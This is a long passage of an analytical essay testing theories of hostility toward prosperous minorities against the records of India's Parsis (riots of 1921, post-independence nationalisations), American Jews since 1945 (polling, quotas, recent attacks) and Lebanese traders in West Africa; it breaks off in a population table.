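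On 17 November the Prince of Wales, later Edward VIII, landed in Bombay. Gandhi's party, the Indian National Congress, had called a general strike for that day. Many Parsis ignored it and joined the crowd at the harbour, where Jejeebhoy's descendant, the fifth baronet, read a formal welcome from the community. Meanwhile Gandhi was burning foreign cloth before an audience of mill workers that Hardiman (2023) puts at 25,000.

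Congress supporters and their Muslim allies had already begun to stop trams on the way to the harbour. They attacked people returning from the ceremony and tore the saris of Parsi women. Over the next two days, crowds of Hindus and Muslims stoned Parsi houses, attacked at least three fire temples and wrecked liquor shops. Parsis and Anglo-Indians fought back and also attacked innocent people. Some Parsis drove through the streets with guns, and others beat men wearing the homespun caps of Gandhi's movement. Parsi rioters also severely injured Burjorji Bharucha, a Parsi who supported Gandhi.

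At least 58 people died in the riot, only two of them Parsis. An early news agency report in the *Auckland Star*, "Prince in Bombay" (1921), lists three Parsis among the dead, along with 14 Muslims, 17 Hindus and two Europeans. The claims for injury or damage suggest an attack on Parsis more than the deaths do, since Parsis filed 132 of the 159 claims, including 14 of the 19 largest. Rioters damaged 135 of the city's 600 licensed liquor premises and destroyed four more.

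The government prosecuted over 400 people. It hanged two, transported two for life and sentenced more than a hundred to imprisonment with hard labour.

Gandhi did more to end the fighting than the courts did. On 19 November he began a fast, his first to stop communal violence, and said he would take only water until peace returned. He condemned the attacks on Parsis and accepted a share of the blame. For several days he also excused the Parsis' own violence, arguing that a majority owes a small minority more than the minority owes the majority. He then collected the signatures of Hindu, Muslim, Parsi, Christian and Jewish leaders for a public appeal. On 22 November he broke the fast before about 150 of the city's leading figures, including liberals who had opposed him. He let them speak, and one criticised him sharply.

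Gandhi then stopped the picketing of liquor shops, and he and Parsi leaders set up a committee to compensate Parsi victims. Congress resolved to protect small minorities, and its volunteers had to pledge themselves to unity among all of India's communities, including the Parsis by name.

Dinyar Patel concludes that this diplomacy worked. Many Parsis objected to a petition thanking the British for their protection, and a Parsi delegate to the next Congress session mentioned the riots almost in passing. Patel admits that the mood of a whole community is hard to judge, and one of his footnotes suggests continuing fear. The number of Parsis in Bombay with a firearms licence rose from 360 in 1921 to 691 at the end of 1922, more than in any other community.

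The 1921 riot is the most relevant of the three to Chua's theory. Mass politics had just begun, and a movement that claimed to represent the majority was angry with a richer minority that would not join it. But the crowds' main complaint was that the Parsis had sided with the British. Their wealth mattered mainly because some of it came from the liquor trade, which Gandhi had condemned by name. Chua's theory would also lead us to expect a candidate to benefit from the attack, but the politician with the most to gain from the majority's support used his influence to stop it.

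### Independence and the nationalisations

The Parsis entered the last decades of British rule with a reputation for loyalty to the Empire. Some claimed to be foreigners, more Iranian than Indian. Yet Parsis had helped lead Congress in its early decades. Dadabhai Naoroji, the first Indian elected to the British Parliament, argued that Britain was draining India of its wealth. He, Pherozeshah Mehta and Dinsha Wacha were prominent in the party's moderate wing. Naoroji's granddaughter Perin Captain joined Gandhi, and in 1921 Ardeshir Godrej gave one of Congress's funds its largest donation up to that time. The government retaliated by cancelling its orders for his safes.

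Some of India's best-known nationalists were Parsis, which made it harder for politicians to portray the community as collaborators. This probably helped the Parsis after 1947, although the same men were already famous in 1921 and their fame did not prevent that year's riot.

India's Constituent Assembly, which wrote the country's constitution, considered reserving seats in the legislatures for religious minorities. Parsi representatives gave up their claim to these seats, and in August 1947 the Assembly's advisory committee recorded that it would reconsider if Parsis failed to win proper representation. Two years later the Assembly dropped reserved seats for all religious minorities, so the Parsis gave up little in the end. Their decision still set them apart from the Anglo-Indians, for whom the constitution provided nominated members.

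The new state soon took over two large businesses with Parsi founders. One was Air India, which began as an airline started by Jehangir (J. R. D.) Tata. The government nationalised it in 1953 along with the country's other scheduled airlines, including those with Hindu owners, and paid compensation. It then made Tata chairman of the state's international airline, a post he held until 1978. In 2022 the government sold Air India back to the Tata group.

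In 1969 Indira Gandhi's government nationalised the fourteen Indian commercial banks with deposits above 500 million rupees. One of them, the Central Bank of India, had a Parsi founder, but the others included one owned by the Hindu Birla family and several owned by people from other communities. The government said it wanted more credit to reach farmers and small firms. Rustom Cooper, a Parsi shareholder, challenged the law under the right to property then in India's constitution, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1970. Parliament passed a new law with fixed compensation, and the banks remained state-owned.

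Neither nationalisation counts as a targeted seizure. Owners of other religions lost their businesses under the same rules, and the assets went to the state, not to rival businessmen from the majority. But general laws can still hurt a minority with unusual occupations more than other groups. Bombay's prohibition laws, which became stricter in 1949, hurt the alcohol trade, in which many Parsis worked, and Parsi landlords in Gujarat lost some of their estates to land reform. Neither measure counts as persecution, because prohibition had long been an aim of Congress and the land laws applied to Hindu landlords too.

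### Charity and the bar on conversion

Parsis often credit their security to their generosity. Jejeebhoy helped pay for a large public hospital in Bombay. The Tata family funded the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, a cancer hospital in Bombay and the institute that later studied Parsi poverty. People of every religion use these institutions, which may well have improved the Parsis' reputation.

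The riot of 1874 is evidence against the stronger claim that charity protects the donor's own family. Jejeebhoy's hospital had provided free treatment for thirty years, yet most of the property in the first street that the crowds attacked belonged to his family. The crowds also desecrated a fire temple he had built and looted a relative's house. Frontline notes that after the following day's fighting, the hospital admitted seven injured Muslims and four injured Parsis.

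Political gifts are more likely to have helped. Ratan Tata, Jehangir Petit and other wealthy Parsis had financed Gandhi's campaign for Indians in South Africa, and several Parsis there had gone to prison with him. Gandhi repeatedly mentioned this debt in 1921, both before and after the riots. His gratitude did not stop the crowds, but it may explain why he worked so hard to win the Parsis back. A leader who did not feel that gratitude might have done less.

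The other supposed protection is the Parsis' refusal to accept converts. Fear of conversion has provoked violence in India, particularly against Christians, and a religion that takes no one from Hinduism or Islam avoids provoking that fear. The *Qissa* records no promise by the first refugees to the king to refuse converts, though popular tradition traces the rule to one. In a 1908 case about the French wife of a Tata, the Bombay High Court held that "Parsi" meant people of Parsi descent through the father, so even a sincere convert would not count as a Parsi.

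The rule may have removed one cause of conflict, but it left others. Two publications, in 1851 and 1874, caused as much anger as a missionary might have. The rule is also not unusual enough to explain the Parsis' security. The Jews of Germany did not seek converts either, and most of Uganda's Asians belonged to communities that made little effort to convert Africans.

The same rule reduces the community's numbers, since many Parsi institutions do not accept the children of women who marry outsiders. It also discourages intermarriage, which Bonacich saw as part of how such minorities could escape hostility. The Parsis have been secure for decades without it, which counts against her prediction for groups that stay apart.

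### Parsis in Zanzibar and Aden

When Gandhi thanked the Parsis in 1921 for their kindness to him abroad, he mentioned Zanzibar and Aden. The Parsi communities there are a useful comparison with the Parsis of Bombay because they had the same religion, tradition of charity and bar on conversion.

In Zanzibar a few hundred Parsis worked as merchants, professionals and officials under British protection. In January 1964, a month after independence, African revolutionaries overthrew the Arab sultan and his elected government. By most estimates they killed thousands of people, mainly Arabs but also South Asians, and the new government confiscated land, houses and businesses, including those of Asians. Most of the Parsis left, including the family of the singer Freddie Mercury, born Farrokh Bulsara, whose father had been a cashier for the British administration. Accounts of the revolution seldom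 distinguish Parsis from other Asians, so it is uncertain how many Parsis died or lost property.

The Parsis of Aden lost their position with less bloodshed. They had been leading shipping agents and merchants in the British port. After Britain withdrew in 1967, a socialist government nationalised foreign businesses, and the remaining Parsis left. In 1976 an Air India aircraft carried their temple's sacred fire to India.

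Charity, good manners and a closed religion were not enough to protect these two communities, so the Parsis' security in India must have come at least partly from India itself or from their position there. In Zanzibar, the revolutionaries saw the Parsis as part of a larger Asian population that had prospered under British rule. In India, they were one minority among many, with a long history in the country and well-known nationalists of their own. India had no such revolution, however, so the comparison cannot show how the Parsis would have fared in one.

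### The record since 1947

Dinyar Patel calls 1921 the last time large numbers of Parsis took part in communal violence. Since independence, individual Parsis have suffered in attacks on others. In 2002, when a Hindu mob attacked a largely Muslim housing complex in Ahmedabad, Azhar Mody, a Parsi boy who lived there, disappeared. His case counts as isolated violence because the mob was targeting Muslims. The community has suffered no mass violence, targeted seizure or expulsion in independent India, so it meets the standard for "secure" from 1947 to 2026.

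Parsis were attacked three times in the century before independence, a risk of about 3 per cent a year. At that rate, as in the earlier calculation, a community has only about a 9 per cent chance of going eighty years without an attack. The quiet since 1947 therefore makes it likely, though not certain, that the danger has fallen. It does not show that independence was the reason, because the quiet had begun a quarter of a century earlier, under the British. Parsis have also moved out of the districts where crowds once attacked them, as Frontline points out, and there are now far fewer of them to attack.

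India's Parsi population peaked at 114,791 in 1941 and had fallen to 69,601 by 2001. DeshGujarat's *Parsi population dips by 22 per cent between 2001-2011* (2016) gives a 2011 count of 57,264. That is a fall of 18 per cent over the decade. The headline's 22 per cent comes from dividing the loss by the 2011 count instead of the 2001 count. No newer census figure exists because India postponed its 2021 census and will not complete the next one until 2027.

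Such a decline could mean that people are fleeing, so its causes matter in judging how secure the Parsis have been. The main cause is a shortage of births, because Parsis marry late or not at all and have few children. Mumbai had 210 Parsi births and 933 Parsi deaths in 2010, a loss of 723 people. Ten years at that rate in Mumbai alone would account for more than half of the national fall between 2001 and 2011. Many Parsis have also emigrated to Britain, North America and Australia, mostly for education and work.

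The Indian state has tried to reverse the decline. In 2013 it launched Jiyo Parsi ("Live, Parsi"), which pays for fertility treatment and helps families with childcare. The government was expanding its efforts in December 2025, according to Greater Kashmir's *As Parsi population declines, Centre steps up efforts to support community* (2025). A government that regarded a rich minority as a threat would be unlikely to fund efforts to increase its numbers. At a meeting of the National Commission for Minorities in 2026, Tamboly warned that on present trends fewer than 10,000 Parsis would remain in India by 2101.

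## Jews in the United States since 1945

Pollsters have asked Americans about Jews since the 1930s, so researchers can track hostility to Jews over almost ninety years, which they cannot do for the Parsis. Hostility peaked around the end of the Second World War and then fell for two decades, while Jews became one of the richest and best-educated groups in the country. If wealth alone made people hate a minority, hostility should have risen. But American Jews also escaped mass violence in the 1940s, when hostility was at its worst, so the later decline cannot fully explain why they were safe.

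### The wartime peak

The question pollsters repeated most often was whether Jews had too much power in the United States. According to *Survey Findings on Antisemitism* (Weil 1990), 41 per cent of Americans said yes in 1937–38 and 55 per cent in 1946. Figures for the peak in 1945 range from 58 to 67 per cent, depending on the survey.

These numbers are approximate because interviewers then could choose whom to question, as long as they filled quotas for certain kinds of people, and the resulting samples did not match the population. Welch, in *American Opinion Toward Jews During the Nazi Era*, reweights several surveys from 1938 to 1945 to correct for this. She finds that attitudes varied with social status, sex, party and, to some extent, region.

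In 1939, about four in ten Americans favoured a policy against Jews that would count as a harm on the five-step scale. Facing History & Ourselves' *American Public Opinion Data* reproduces a poll from that year in which people chose between several statements. About 32 per cent agreed that Jews had somewhat different business methods and that "measures should be taken" to stop them getting too much power in business. Nearly 10 per cent wanted to deport Jews to a new homeland as fast as could be done humanely.

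Far fewer people mentioned Jews when they had to name a threatening group themselves. In 1943 the pollster Elmo Roper asked whether any groups might harm the country's future "unless they are curbed". Fourteen per cent named Jews and 16 per cent named black Americans, according to *Considerable Prejudice Against Jews in America Disclosed by National Poll* (1945), a report by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA). In another Roper survey with almost the same question, only 5.1 per cent named Jews, according to JTA's *Growth of Anti-Semitism in U.S. Halted but Has Not Decreased*. Many people who agreed that Jews had too much power evidently did not think of them as a danger until a pollster raised the subject.

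The complaints were partly economic, as Bonacich and Chua would expect. JTA's *Poll Reveals Majority Here Would Bar Doors to Refugees* lists reasons people gave for antisemitism before the war, including envy of Jews' accomplishments and the charge that Jews "control and monopolize enterprise". In another poll, 36 per cent resented Jewish economic power and 21 per cent thought Jews had too much of a voice in government. But JTA's *Half of U.S. Population Has Bias Against a Minority* reports that economic resentment was strongest on farms and in small communities away from the Northeast. Most Jewish wealth was in the Northeast, so the conflicts of interest that Bonacich describes should have been most common there. This pattern looks more like inherited prejudice.

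### How quotas, covenants and job discrimination ended

Universities usually limited Jewish admissions without announcing it. In 1922 more than a fifth of Harvard's students were Jewish, and its president, A. Lawrence Lowell, proposed a cap of 15 per cent. The faculty rejected the cap, but Harvard then began to judge applicants partly on "character" and to ask for photographs, and the Jewish share of new students fell to about 15 per cent. Other leading colleges and many medical schools had similar limits.

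New York passed a law against discrimination in college admissions in 1948, and New Jersey and Massachusetts followed in 1949. Universities were also expanding quickly, so admitting more Jewish students no longer meant turning away as many others. Yale kept an informal limit on Jewish students into the early 1960s, though public opinion had changed by then. According to JTA's account of a 1966 book, *Jews in the Mind of America*, Americans widely approved of college quotas for Jews in the 1940s but later came to disapprove of them.

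Restrictive covenants were clauses in property deeds that forbade the owner to sell or rent to members of certain groups. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled in *Shelley v. Kraemer*, a case about a black family in St Louis, that courts could not enforce racial covenants. Owners and estate agents could still follow them voluntarily, and some found other ways to exclude buyers. In Grosse Pointe, a rich suburb of Detroit, they hired private detectives to report on would-be buyers and gave each buyer a score. Most buyers needed 50 points to pass, but Jews needed 85. The system became public in 1960. Congress banned religious and racial discrimination in most housing in 1968.

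Before the war, some employers advertised openly for Christians, and many banks, law firms and hospitals hired few Jews or none. In 1945 New York became the first state to ban discrimination by private employers on grounds of race or creed, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 extended the ban to most of the country's larger employers. Some fields still changed slowly. JTA reports that in 1966 the American Jewish Committee, an advocacy organisation, examined New York City's 50 mutual savings banks. The number of Jewish trustees had risen from 22 to 30 in a year, after the committee publicly accused the banks of discrimination. But fewer than 2.5 per cent of the banks' 400 executives were Jewish, in a city where roughly a quarter of the population was.

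Despite such exceptions, most of these barriers were gone by the early 1960s, according to My Jewish Learning's *1950s America*, an extract from Jonathan Sarna's history of American Judaism. Almost all resorts and housing developments had dropped their restrictive clauses by then. Sarna credits state and federal laws, pressure from returning veterans, exposure by government and the media, and the stigma of being compared to the Nazis.

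### The decline in hostility

The sociologist Charles Stember compiled polls from 1937 to 1963 for *Jews in the Mind of America*. He found that open antisemitism had declined sharply since peaking in about 1944. Americans had become more willing to accept Jews as neighbours, colleagues, fellow students and marriage partners, and fewer thought of Jews as a race. Events that some had feared would revive hostility, such as the trials of atomic spies, had not done so.

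The table gives some of the figures that Weil collected, as percentages of Americans.

| Year | Jews have too much power | Jews have too much power in business | Would not vote for a Jew from their own party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1937–38 | 41 | 47 | 46 |
| 1946 | 55 | 43 | – |
| 1952 | 34 | – | 49 |
| 1960 | – | – | 22 |
| 1962 | 17 | 47 | – |
| 1964 | 11 | 26 | – |
| 1969 | – | – | 8 |
| 1975 | 37 | – | – |
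| 1981 | 20 | 33 | – |
| 1987 | 21 | – | – |

The three attitudes declined at different times. Belief that Jews had too much power in general fell first, soon after the war, and had more than halved by 1962. Refusal to vote for a Jewish candidate was no lower in 1952 than before the war, but it more than halved by 1960. Belief that Jews had too much power in business was as common in 1962 as in 1937–38. Americans apparently became willing to elect Jews before they stopped resenting Jewish business success. The belief about business power then fell from 47 per cent in 1962 to 26 per cent in 1964, a drop so steep that a change of survey probably accounts for part of it.

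Small changes in the wording of a survey question can greatly affect the results. In 1963, 17 per cent said they would not vote for a Jewish candidate, but 45 per cent objected to one in 1964, when the question was different. Events could also temporarily reverse the trend. After the oil crisis of the early 1970s, when Arab producers cut supplies to countries that supported Israel, the share who believed Jews had too much power rose to 37 per cent in 1975, but it was back to 19 per cent two years later. Weil notes that most Americans blamed the oil companies, the Arab states and the president for the crisis, not Jews.

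The share of non-Jewish Americans classed as prejudiced against Jews fell from 37 per cent in 1964 to 23 per cent in 1981. The polling firm Yankelovich, Skelly and White conducted the 1981 survey, repeating questions from a 1964 University of California study. It classed people as prejudiced if they agreed with at least five of about a dozen hostile statements. In 1981 another 32 per cent were "neutral", with no strong views about Jews, and 45 per cent were unprejudiced. JTA reported that the share of antisemites had fallen from 45 to 34 per cent, but those figures leave out the neutral group, so the 34 per cent is 23 divided by the sum of 23 and 45.

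Tobin, in *Jewish Perceptions of Antisemitism and Antisemitic Perceptions About Jews*, disputes the firm's optimism. Most of the hostile beliefs had become less common. For example, the share who thought Jews more willing than others to use shady practices fell from 48 to 33 per cent. But the beliefs Tobin considers most hostile had become more common. The share who thought Jews had too much power in the United States rose from 13 to 23 per cent, and the share who thought them more loyal to Israel than to America rose from 39 to 48. (These percentages exclude people with no opinion, so they differ slightly from Weil's.) Tobin argues that an index that counts all beliefs equally can fall while the most dangerous ones spread. He has a point, since a government is more likely to act against a group it considers powerful and disloyal than against one it finds irritating.

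A longer series comes from the American National Election Studies, academic surveys in which respondents rate groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. *From Antisemitism to Philosemitism?* gives an average rating for Jews of 62.4 in 1964 and 70.5 in 2016. The average peaked at 74.8 in 1972 and has since moved up and down without much overall change. The long-term trend is about 0.07 points a year, or less than four points over the whole period, and the survey year explains almost none of the variation in individual ratings. Warmth towards Jews was therefore already normal by the mid-1960s, and the series starts too late to capture the larger change after 1945.

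### Income and education

Jews rose quickly in income and occupation during the same years. By 1955, according to Sarna, the descendants of Eastern European immigrants had more or less caught up with the German Jews who had arrived earlier. Few Jewish manual workers had sons who did manual work, and many of the younger generation became engineers, architects, journalists or college teachers.

Smith (1991), in *What Do Americans Think About Jews?*, uses a large national survey to compare thirty ethnic groups. Jews ranked first in average family income and third in years of schooling, but only fifteenth in social standing, which he measured by asking people to place each group on a nine-rung ladder. Groups with more income and education generally ranked higher in standing, so Smith concludes that being Jewish still carried a social penalty. The penalty had shrunk somewhat, as the rating of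 Jews rose by 17.8 per cent between 1965 and 1989, twice the average increase for all groups.

The gap in income and education persists. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 58 per cent of Jewish adults were college graduates, compared with 29 per cent of all American adults, and 23 per cent reported a family income of $200,000 or more, compared with 4 per cent. About one in ten Jewish adults had a family income below $30,000, a much smaller share than in the country as a whole. American Jews clearly meet the standard for "prosperous", and the evidence covers ordinary members of the community as well as the owners of large companies.

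### Which explanations fit the dates

Historians offer many reasons for the decline in hostility, and these can be tested against the polls. A convincing explanation has to account for a large change soon after 1945. Stember puts the peak of hostility in about 1944, and the historian David Hollinger, quoted in *The 1940s as the Decade of the Anti-Antisemitism Novel* (2021), dates the sharp fall in the polls to 1947.

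Many Americans condemned Nazi persecution and still held antisemitic views, which weakens the common explanation that the Nazis discredited antisemitism. In November 1938, according to Facing History & Ourselves, 88 per cent disapproved of the Nazi treatment of Jews, but 69 per cent opposed admitting more Jewish exiles from Germany. Belief that Jews had too much power in the United States then rose for another seven years. In 1946, after newsreels had shown the concentration camps, more than half the public still held it.

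Hollinger gives more weight to a campaign by liberal journalists and politicians, who attacked discrimination as un-American just after a war against Hitler. Novelists and film-makers took up the subject too. Laura Hobson's 1947 novel *Gentleman's Agreement*, about a journalist who pretends to be Jewish, became an Oscar-winning film the same year. This explanation fits the dates better. It also suggests that some people only became more careful about what they told pollsters. The historian Leonard Dinnerstein thinks antisemitism became unfashionable and went "underground". But between 1946 and 1950, the share of Americans who had heard any criticism of Jews in the previous six months fell from 64 to 24 per cent, so people were at least criticising Jews much less in private conversation as well.

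About half a million Jews served in the American forces during the Second World War. Hostility toward Jews was at its worst in those same years, so their service did not win over the public at once. It probably had more effect after the war, when veterans demanded equal treatment and employers found it embarrassing to refuse them.

The GI Bill of 1944 paid for veterans to go to college and helped them buy homes. It sped up the rise of many Jewish families and brought Jewish and Christian students together, but few veterans had graduated by 1947. The move to the suburbs came mostly in the 1950s. Both changes therefore explain the second stage of the decline, when refusal to vote for a Jewish candidate fell from 49 to 22 per cent, better than they explain the first. Contact between Jews and Christians in the suburbs was also limited, because many Jews settled near other Jews.

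The alliance of Jewish and black organisations against discrimination seems to explain the end of the quotas better than it explains the change in attitudes. The organisations had campaigned together for state laws from the 1940s, but the share of people who believed Jews had too much power had already fallen to 11 per cent by the time of the Civil Rights Act. Support for civil rights also made Jews a target. White supremacists bombed Atlanta's oldest synagogue in 1958, and the Ku Klux Klan bombed a synagogue in Jackson, Mississippi, in 1967.

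The alliance then weakened over issues such as racial preferences in hiring and admissions. According to Weil, the share of black Americans who thought Jews had too much power rose from 9 to 38 per cent between 1964 and 1981, while among white non-Jews it rose from 11 to 17 per cent. He sees much of this as a conflict of interests, partly because Jews were more liberal than other white Americans on racial discrimination but much less favourable to policies that might put Jews at a disadvantage. Weil thinks such conflicts are less dangerous than prejudice because the two sides can bargain.

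Wertheimer, in *Antisemitism in the United States*, considers conditions that long predate 1945. The Constitution established no official church, so Jews never had to win equality from one. The country also contained many religious and ethnic minorities, and bigots often hated other groups more than Jews. In New Amsterdam in the 1650s, Governor Peter Stuyvesant tried to keep Jews out but treated Quakers even more harshly. Later, Catholics, Mormons, and black and Asian Americans faced worse treatment than Jews.

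Neither condition can explain why hostility fell in the late 1940s, because both had existed since the country's founding. The argument that other groups attracted the hatred also fits poorly with Roper's 1943 poll, in which people named Jews as a danger almost as often as they named black Americans. According to the psychologist Thomas Pettigrew, hostility to both groups then declined together, so Americans did not simply transfer their dislike from one to the other. These conditions may still help to explain why high hostility in the 1940s did not lead to mass violence against Jews. The government was capable of acting against an unpopular minority in those years, since it removed people of Japanese descent from the West Coast.

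The pollster Daniel Yankelovich credited the later decline to the deaths of older, more prejudiced people. In 1981, 31 per cent of people aged 55 or over were prejudiced, compared with 16 per cent of those under 30. His explanation is plausible for a change over seventeen years, but generations turn over too slowly to explain a fall from 55 to 34 per cent between 1946 and 1952.

The evidence suggests that attitudes toward Jews changed in two stages. First, campaigners made open antisemitism disreputable in the years after the war. Then new laws, universities and workplaces brought many more Americans into everyday contact with Jews.

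### The "golden age" and its critics

Benjamin Epstein, a director of the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish organisation that fights antisemitism, called the two decades after the war a "golden age". He thought American Jews had achieved more security and acceptance than any Jewish community since ancient times. Critics object that this account makes earlier antisemitism look like a brief aberration and leaves out the antisemitism that continued.

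In *Anti-Semitism and American History*, Sarna (1981) criticises many older histories for trying to show that hatred of Jews was foreign to America and so playing down contrary evidence, such as a mob attack on a Jewish funeral in colonial New York. He is equally critical of writers who ask whether the Holocaust could happen in America and always answer yes. He describes American attitudes as ambivalent, since people could admire a Jewish neighbour and still believe the Christian stereotype of Jews as greedy or sinister.

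The decades before 1945 were worse. In 1862, during the Civil War, General Ulysses Grant ordered all Jews out of the military district he commanded because he blamed them for illegal trade. President Abraham Lincoln soon had the order revoked. In 1893 night riders in southern Mississippi burned dozens of farmhouses owned by Jewish landlords, which is close to the kind of conflict Bonacich describes. In 1915 a mob in Georgia lynched Leo Frank, a Jewish factory manager convicted of murder on weak evidence. During the Second World War, gangs of youths beat up Jews in Boston and New York.

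A record that starts in 1945 leaves all this out, but it does not omit a massacre or a general seizure of property, the way a history of Uganda's Asians starting in 1986 would. On the five-step scale, American Jews were already fairly secure before most of their neighbours accepted them.

The objection that antisemitism continued after 1945 is also sound. In a 1980 survey of Jews that Tobin discusses, nearly two in five of those under 30 said they had experienced antisemitism in the previous year. Scholars writing about Stember's findings in 1966, long before the attacks of the past decade, disagreed about whether widespread hostility might return. The historian John Higham thought the earlier hostility had been a passing phase while immigrants adapted. Ben Halpern, the most pessimistic, thought that Christians everywhere moved between tolerating Jews and rejecting them.

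### Attacks and attitudes from 2018 to 2026

On 27 October 2018 a gunman killed eleven worshippers at the Tree of Life synagogue building in Pittsburgh, the deadliest attack on Jews in American history. He was angry with a Jewish charity that helped refugees and believed that Jews were bringing in immigrants to destroy white Americans. A federal jury sentenced him to death in 2023. Another gunman killed a woman at a synagogue in Poway, California, in April 2019. That December, two attackers killed a police officer in Jersey City and then three people in a kosher shop. Later that month, a man with a machete fatally wounded a guest at a rabbi's home in Monsey, New York.

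The attacks of 2025 were connected with the war in Gaza. On 21 May a gunman shot and killed two Israeli embassy employees outside the Capital Jewish Museum in Washington. On 1 June a man threw firebombs at people in Boulder, Colorado, who were marching in support of Israeli hostages. He injured more than a dozen, including an 82-year-old woman who later died.

In January 2026 an arsonist badly damaged the synagogue in Jackson that the Klan had bombed in 1967. In March a man drove a vehicle into Temple Israel, a large synagogue in West Bloomfield, Michigan. He died in the attack, and a security guard was injured.

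The attacks in this list killed about twenty people in all. In the best-documented cases, the attackers were motivated more by their views on immigration or Israel than by envy of Jewish wealth, though the belief that Jews secretly control events often has an economic side.

Two organisations publish yearly counts of lesser incidents. One is the FBI, which collects reports of hate crimes from police forces. It recorded 1,122 anti-Jewish incidents in 2022, 1,832 in 2023 and 1,938 in 2024. The 2024 figure was about a sixth of all recorded hate crimes, although Jews are only about 2 per cent of the population. It amounts to one reported incident for every 3,600 of the country's roughly seven million Jews. Most incidents were vandalism or intimidation. The true number is probably higher, since some victims do not go to the police and some police forces do not report to the FBI.

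The ADL's annual audit also includes harassment that is not a crime. It listed 3,697 incidents in 2022, 8,873 in 2023 and 9,354 in 2024. The 2024 total consisted of 6,552 cases of harassment, 2,606 of vandalism and 196 of assault. Critics, including some Jewish journalists, object that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 the ADL began counting some slogans at anti-Israel rallies that it would previously have left out. The ADL replies that such slogans frighten Jews and that its count would have about doubled in 2023 even under the old rules.

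The FBI's figures help settle part of this dispute because they exclude lawful rallies. They rose by 63 per cent between 2022 and 2023, while the ADL's rose by 140 per cent. Hostile acts therefore did increase, but the ADL's totals are a poor guide to how much. Neither series fully separates a rise in incidents from a rise in reporting.

In September 2024, a Heritage Foundation poll found that 17 per cent of the public thought Jews had too much power, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Polls Regarding Anti-Semitism in the United States*. That is slightly below the 20 per cent of 1981, though the wording may differ. In 2003, nine in ten Americans said they would vote for a Jewish presidential candidate. That year, 9 per cent told Gallup that antisemitism was a very serious problem, but by 2024, 49 per cent considered it very serious.

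The larger change is that younger Americans are now more prejudiced against Jews than older ones. In a 2024 ADL survey, baby boomers agreed with an average of 3.1 anti-Jewish statements from a list, Generation X with 4.2, millennials with 5.4 and the youngest adults with 5. In 1981 older people were more prejudiced, and Yankelovich found it encouraging that younger generations would replace them. If this reversal lasts, that replacement will start to increase hostility instead.

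Opinions about Israel complicate any such comparison, since a person can oppose the state without disliking American Jews. Jewish Virtual Library's *Anti-Semitic Propensities in the United States* records a Harvard CAPS–Harris poll of May 2026 in which 30 per cent said the Democratic Party should welcome candidates who call for the destruction of Israel as the homeland of the Jewish people. That position is extreme, but it is weak evidence of what those respondents would do to Jews in America.

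### Grading the record

Social exclusion of Jews was widespread in 1945 and much rarer by the mid-1960s, though it never ended. Legal exclusion was milder. No federal law barred Jews from citizenship, office or trades, but until 1948 courts could enforce covenants that kept them out of certain neighbourhoods. Isolated violence against Jews has occurred throughout the period and has become deadlier since 2018.

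Private individuals committed this violence, and police and prosecutors pursued them. The federal government now spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on security for synagogues and other places at risk. No American government since 1945 has seized property because its owners were Jewish or tried to expel Jews. Weil argues that the state's conduct matters more than popular feeling, because hostile crowds could carry out pogroms but only a state could organise the Holocaust.

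The Crown Heights riot of 1991 is the hardest event to grade. On 19 August a car in the motorcade of a Hasidic rabbi hit two black children in Brooklyn, killing one, seven-year-old Gavin Cato. Hours later a group of young black men surrounded Yankel Rosenbaum, a Jewish student from Australia, and one of them stabbed him to death. For three days crowds attacked Jews, their homes and police officers, until the city sent in enough police to stop them. A state inquiry criticised the police and the mayor for responding too slowly.

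Like the Crown Heights riot, the Bombay riot of 1851 killed only one person, yet it counts as mass violence. It lasted about a month and included the sacking of temples, while the violence in Brooklyn stayed within one neighbourhood of a city with more than a million Jews. On the five-step scale, mass violence means attacks across a town or a country, so Crown Heights falls just short. American Jews therefore count as secure from 1945 to 2026, although a stricter reader could reasonably exclude those three days.

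## Lebanese merchants in West Africa

Most Lebanese in West Africa have not had full citizenship, unlike American Jews, who have had it for as long as they have counted as secure. Several governments in the region have written laws to deny it to the Lebanese. Of the three communities, only the Lebanese plainly fall under Chua's theory. They are still in the region more than a century after the first of them arrived, but many had to leave Ghana in 1969, and families who lost a business in one country have often started again in another. Their record therefore looks better for the region as a whole than for some of its countries.

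### From peddlers to factory owners

The first Lebanese landed at Dakar, in Senegal, in the 1860s. According to *Race, Identity and Citizenship in Black Africa* (Akyeampong, 2006), some may have thought they were going to America, while others had run out of money for the Atlantic crossing by the time they reached Marseille. Maronite Christians were prominent among the early migrants, but Shia Muslims from southern Lebanon later outnumbered them.

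Historians disagree about why the Lebanese emigrated. In *The Lebanese Community in the Ivory Coast*, an essay first published in 1992, Bigo (2019) points to a crisis in silk farming that ruined many peasants in the mid-nineteenth century. The historian Andrew Arsan dates the start of the migration to the 1880s, when a silk boom gave families enough savings to pay for the passage but also made land too expensive to buy. In *Not Quite White*, a review of Arsan's book, Jackson (2015) finds this account convincing.

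European firms wanted crops from farmers far inland, but their European employees refused to live there for the wages on offer, and the firms did not trust Africans with their goods. Newly arrived Lebanese peddlers became the middlemen. A firm gave goods on credit to a large merchant in a port, who passed smaller amounts to shopkeepers and travelling agents, who in turn gave credit to farmers. After the harvest, the farmers paid in crops, which went back along the same chain for export. A trader could profit twice, by dividing imports into quantities that a farmer could afford and by combining small harvests into loads worth shipping.

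During the Second World War, many European agents left Côte d'Ivoire, and Lebanese traders there began importing goods themselves. By 1960 they had moved into timber, transport, property, baking and printing. In Ghana, the Laba family started in general trade in the late nineteenth century. It has made foam mattresses since 1969 and plastic pipes since 1995, and was the first in the country to manufacture satellite dishes.

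Like the Parsis' steelworks, these factories do not fit Bonacich's picture of traders who keep their capital liquid because they plan to go home. Akyeampong argues that the Lebanese came to settle, citing the very few in the British colonies who applied for Lebanese nationality when it became available in the 1920s. But Winder (1962), in *The Lebanese in West Africa*, states that the vast majority of the migrants took up the nationality of their country of origin. The nationality figures are therefore weak evidence of what the migrants intended, but the families who built factories after independence had clearly decided to stay long-term.

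### Numbers and economic share

The early figures in the table are estimates by a Lebanese writer, which Winder reprints. They are close to the colonial census counts for the Gold Coast (now Ghana) and Nigeria. The figure for Côte d'Ivoire is Bigo's. The later figures are from different years and were made with different methods.

| Country | Around 1931 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Senegal | 3,000 | Often put at 20,000–30,000, without a reliable count |
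| Guinea | 1,800 | Unknown |
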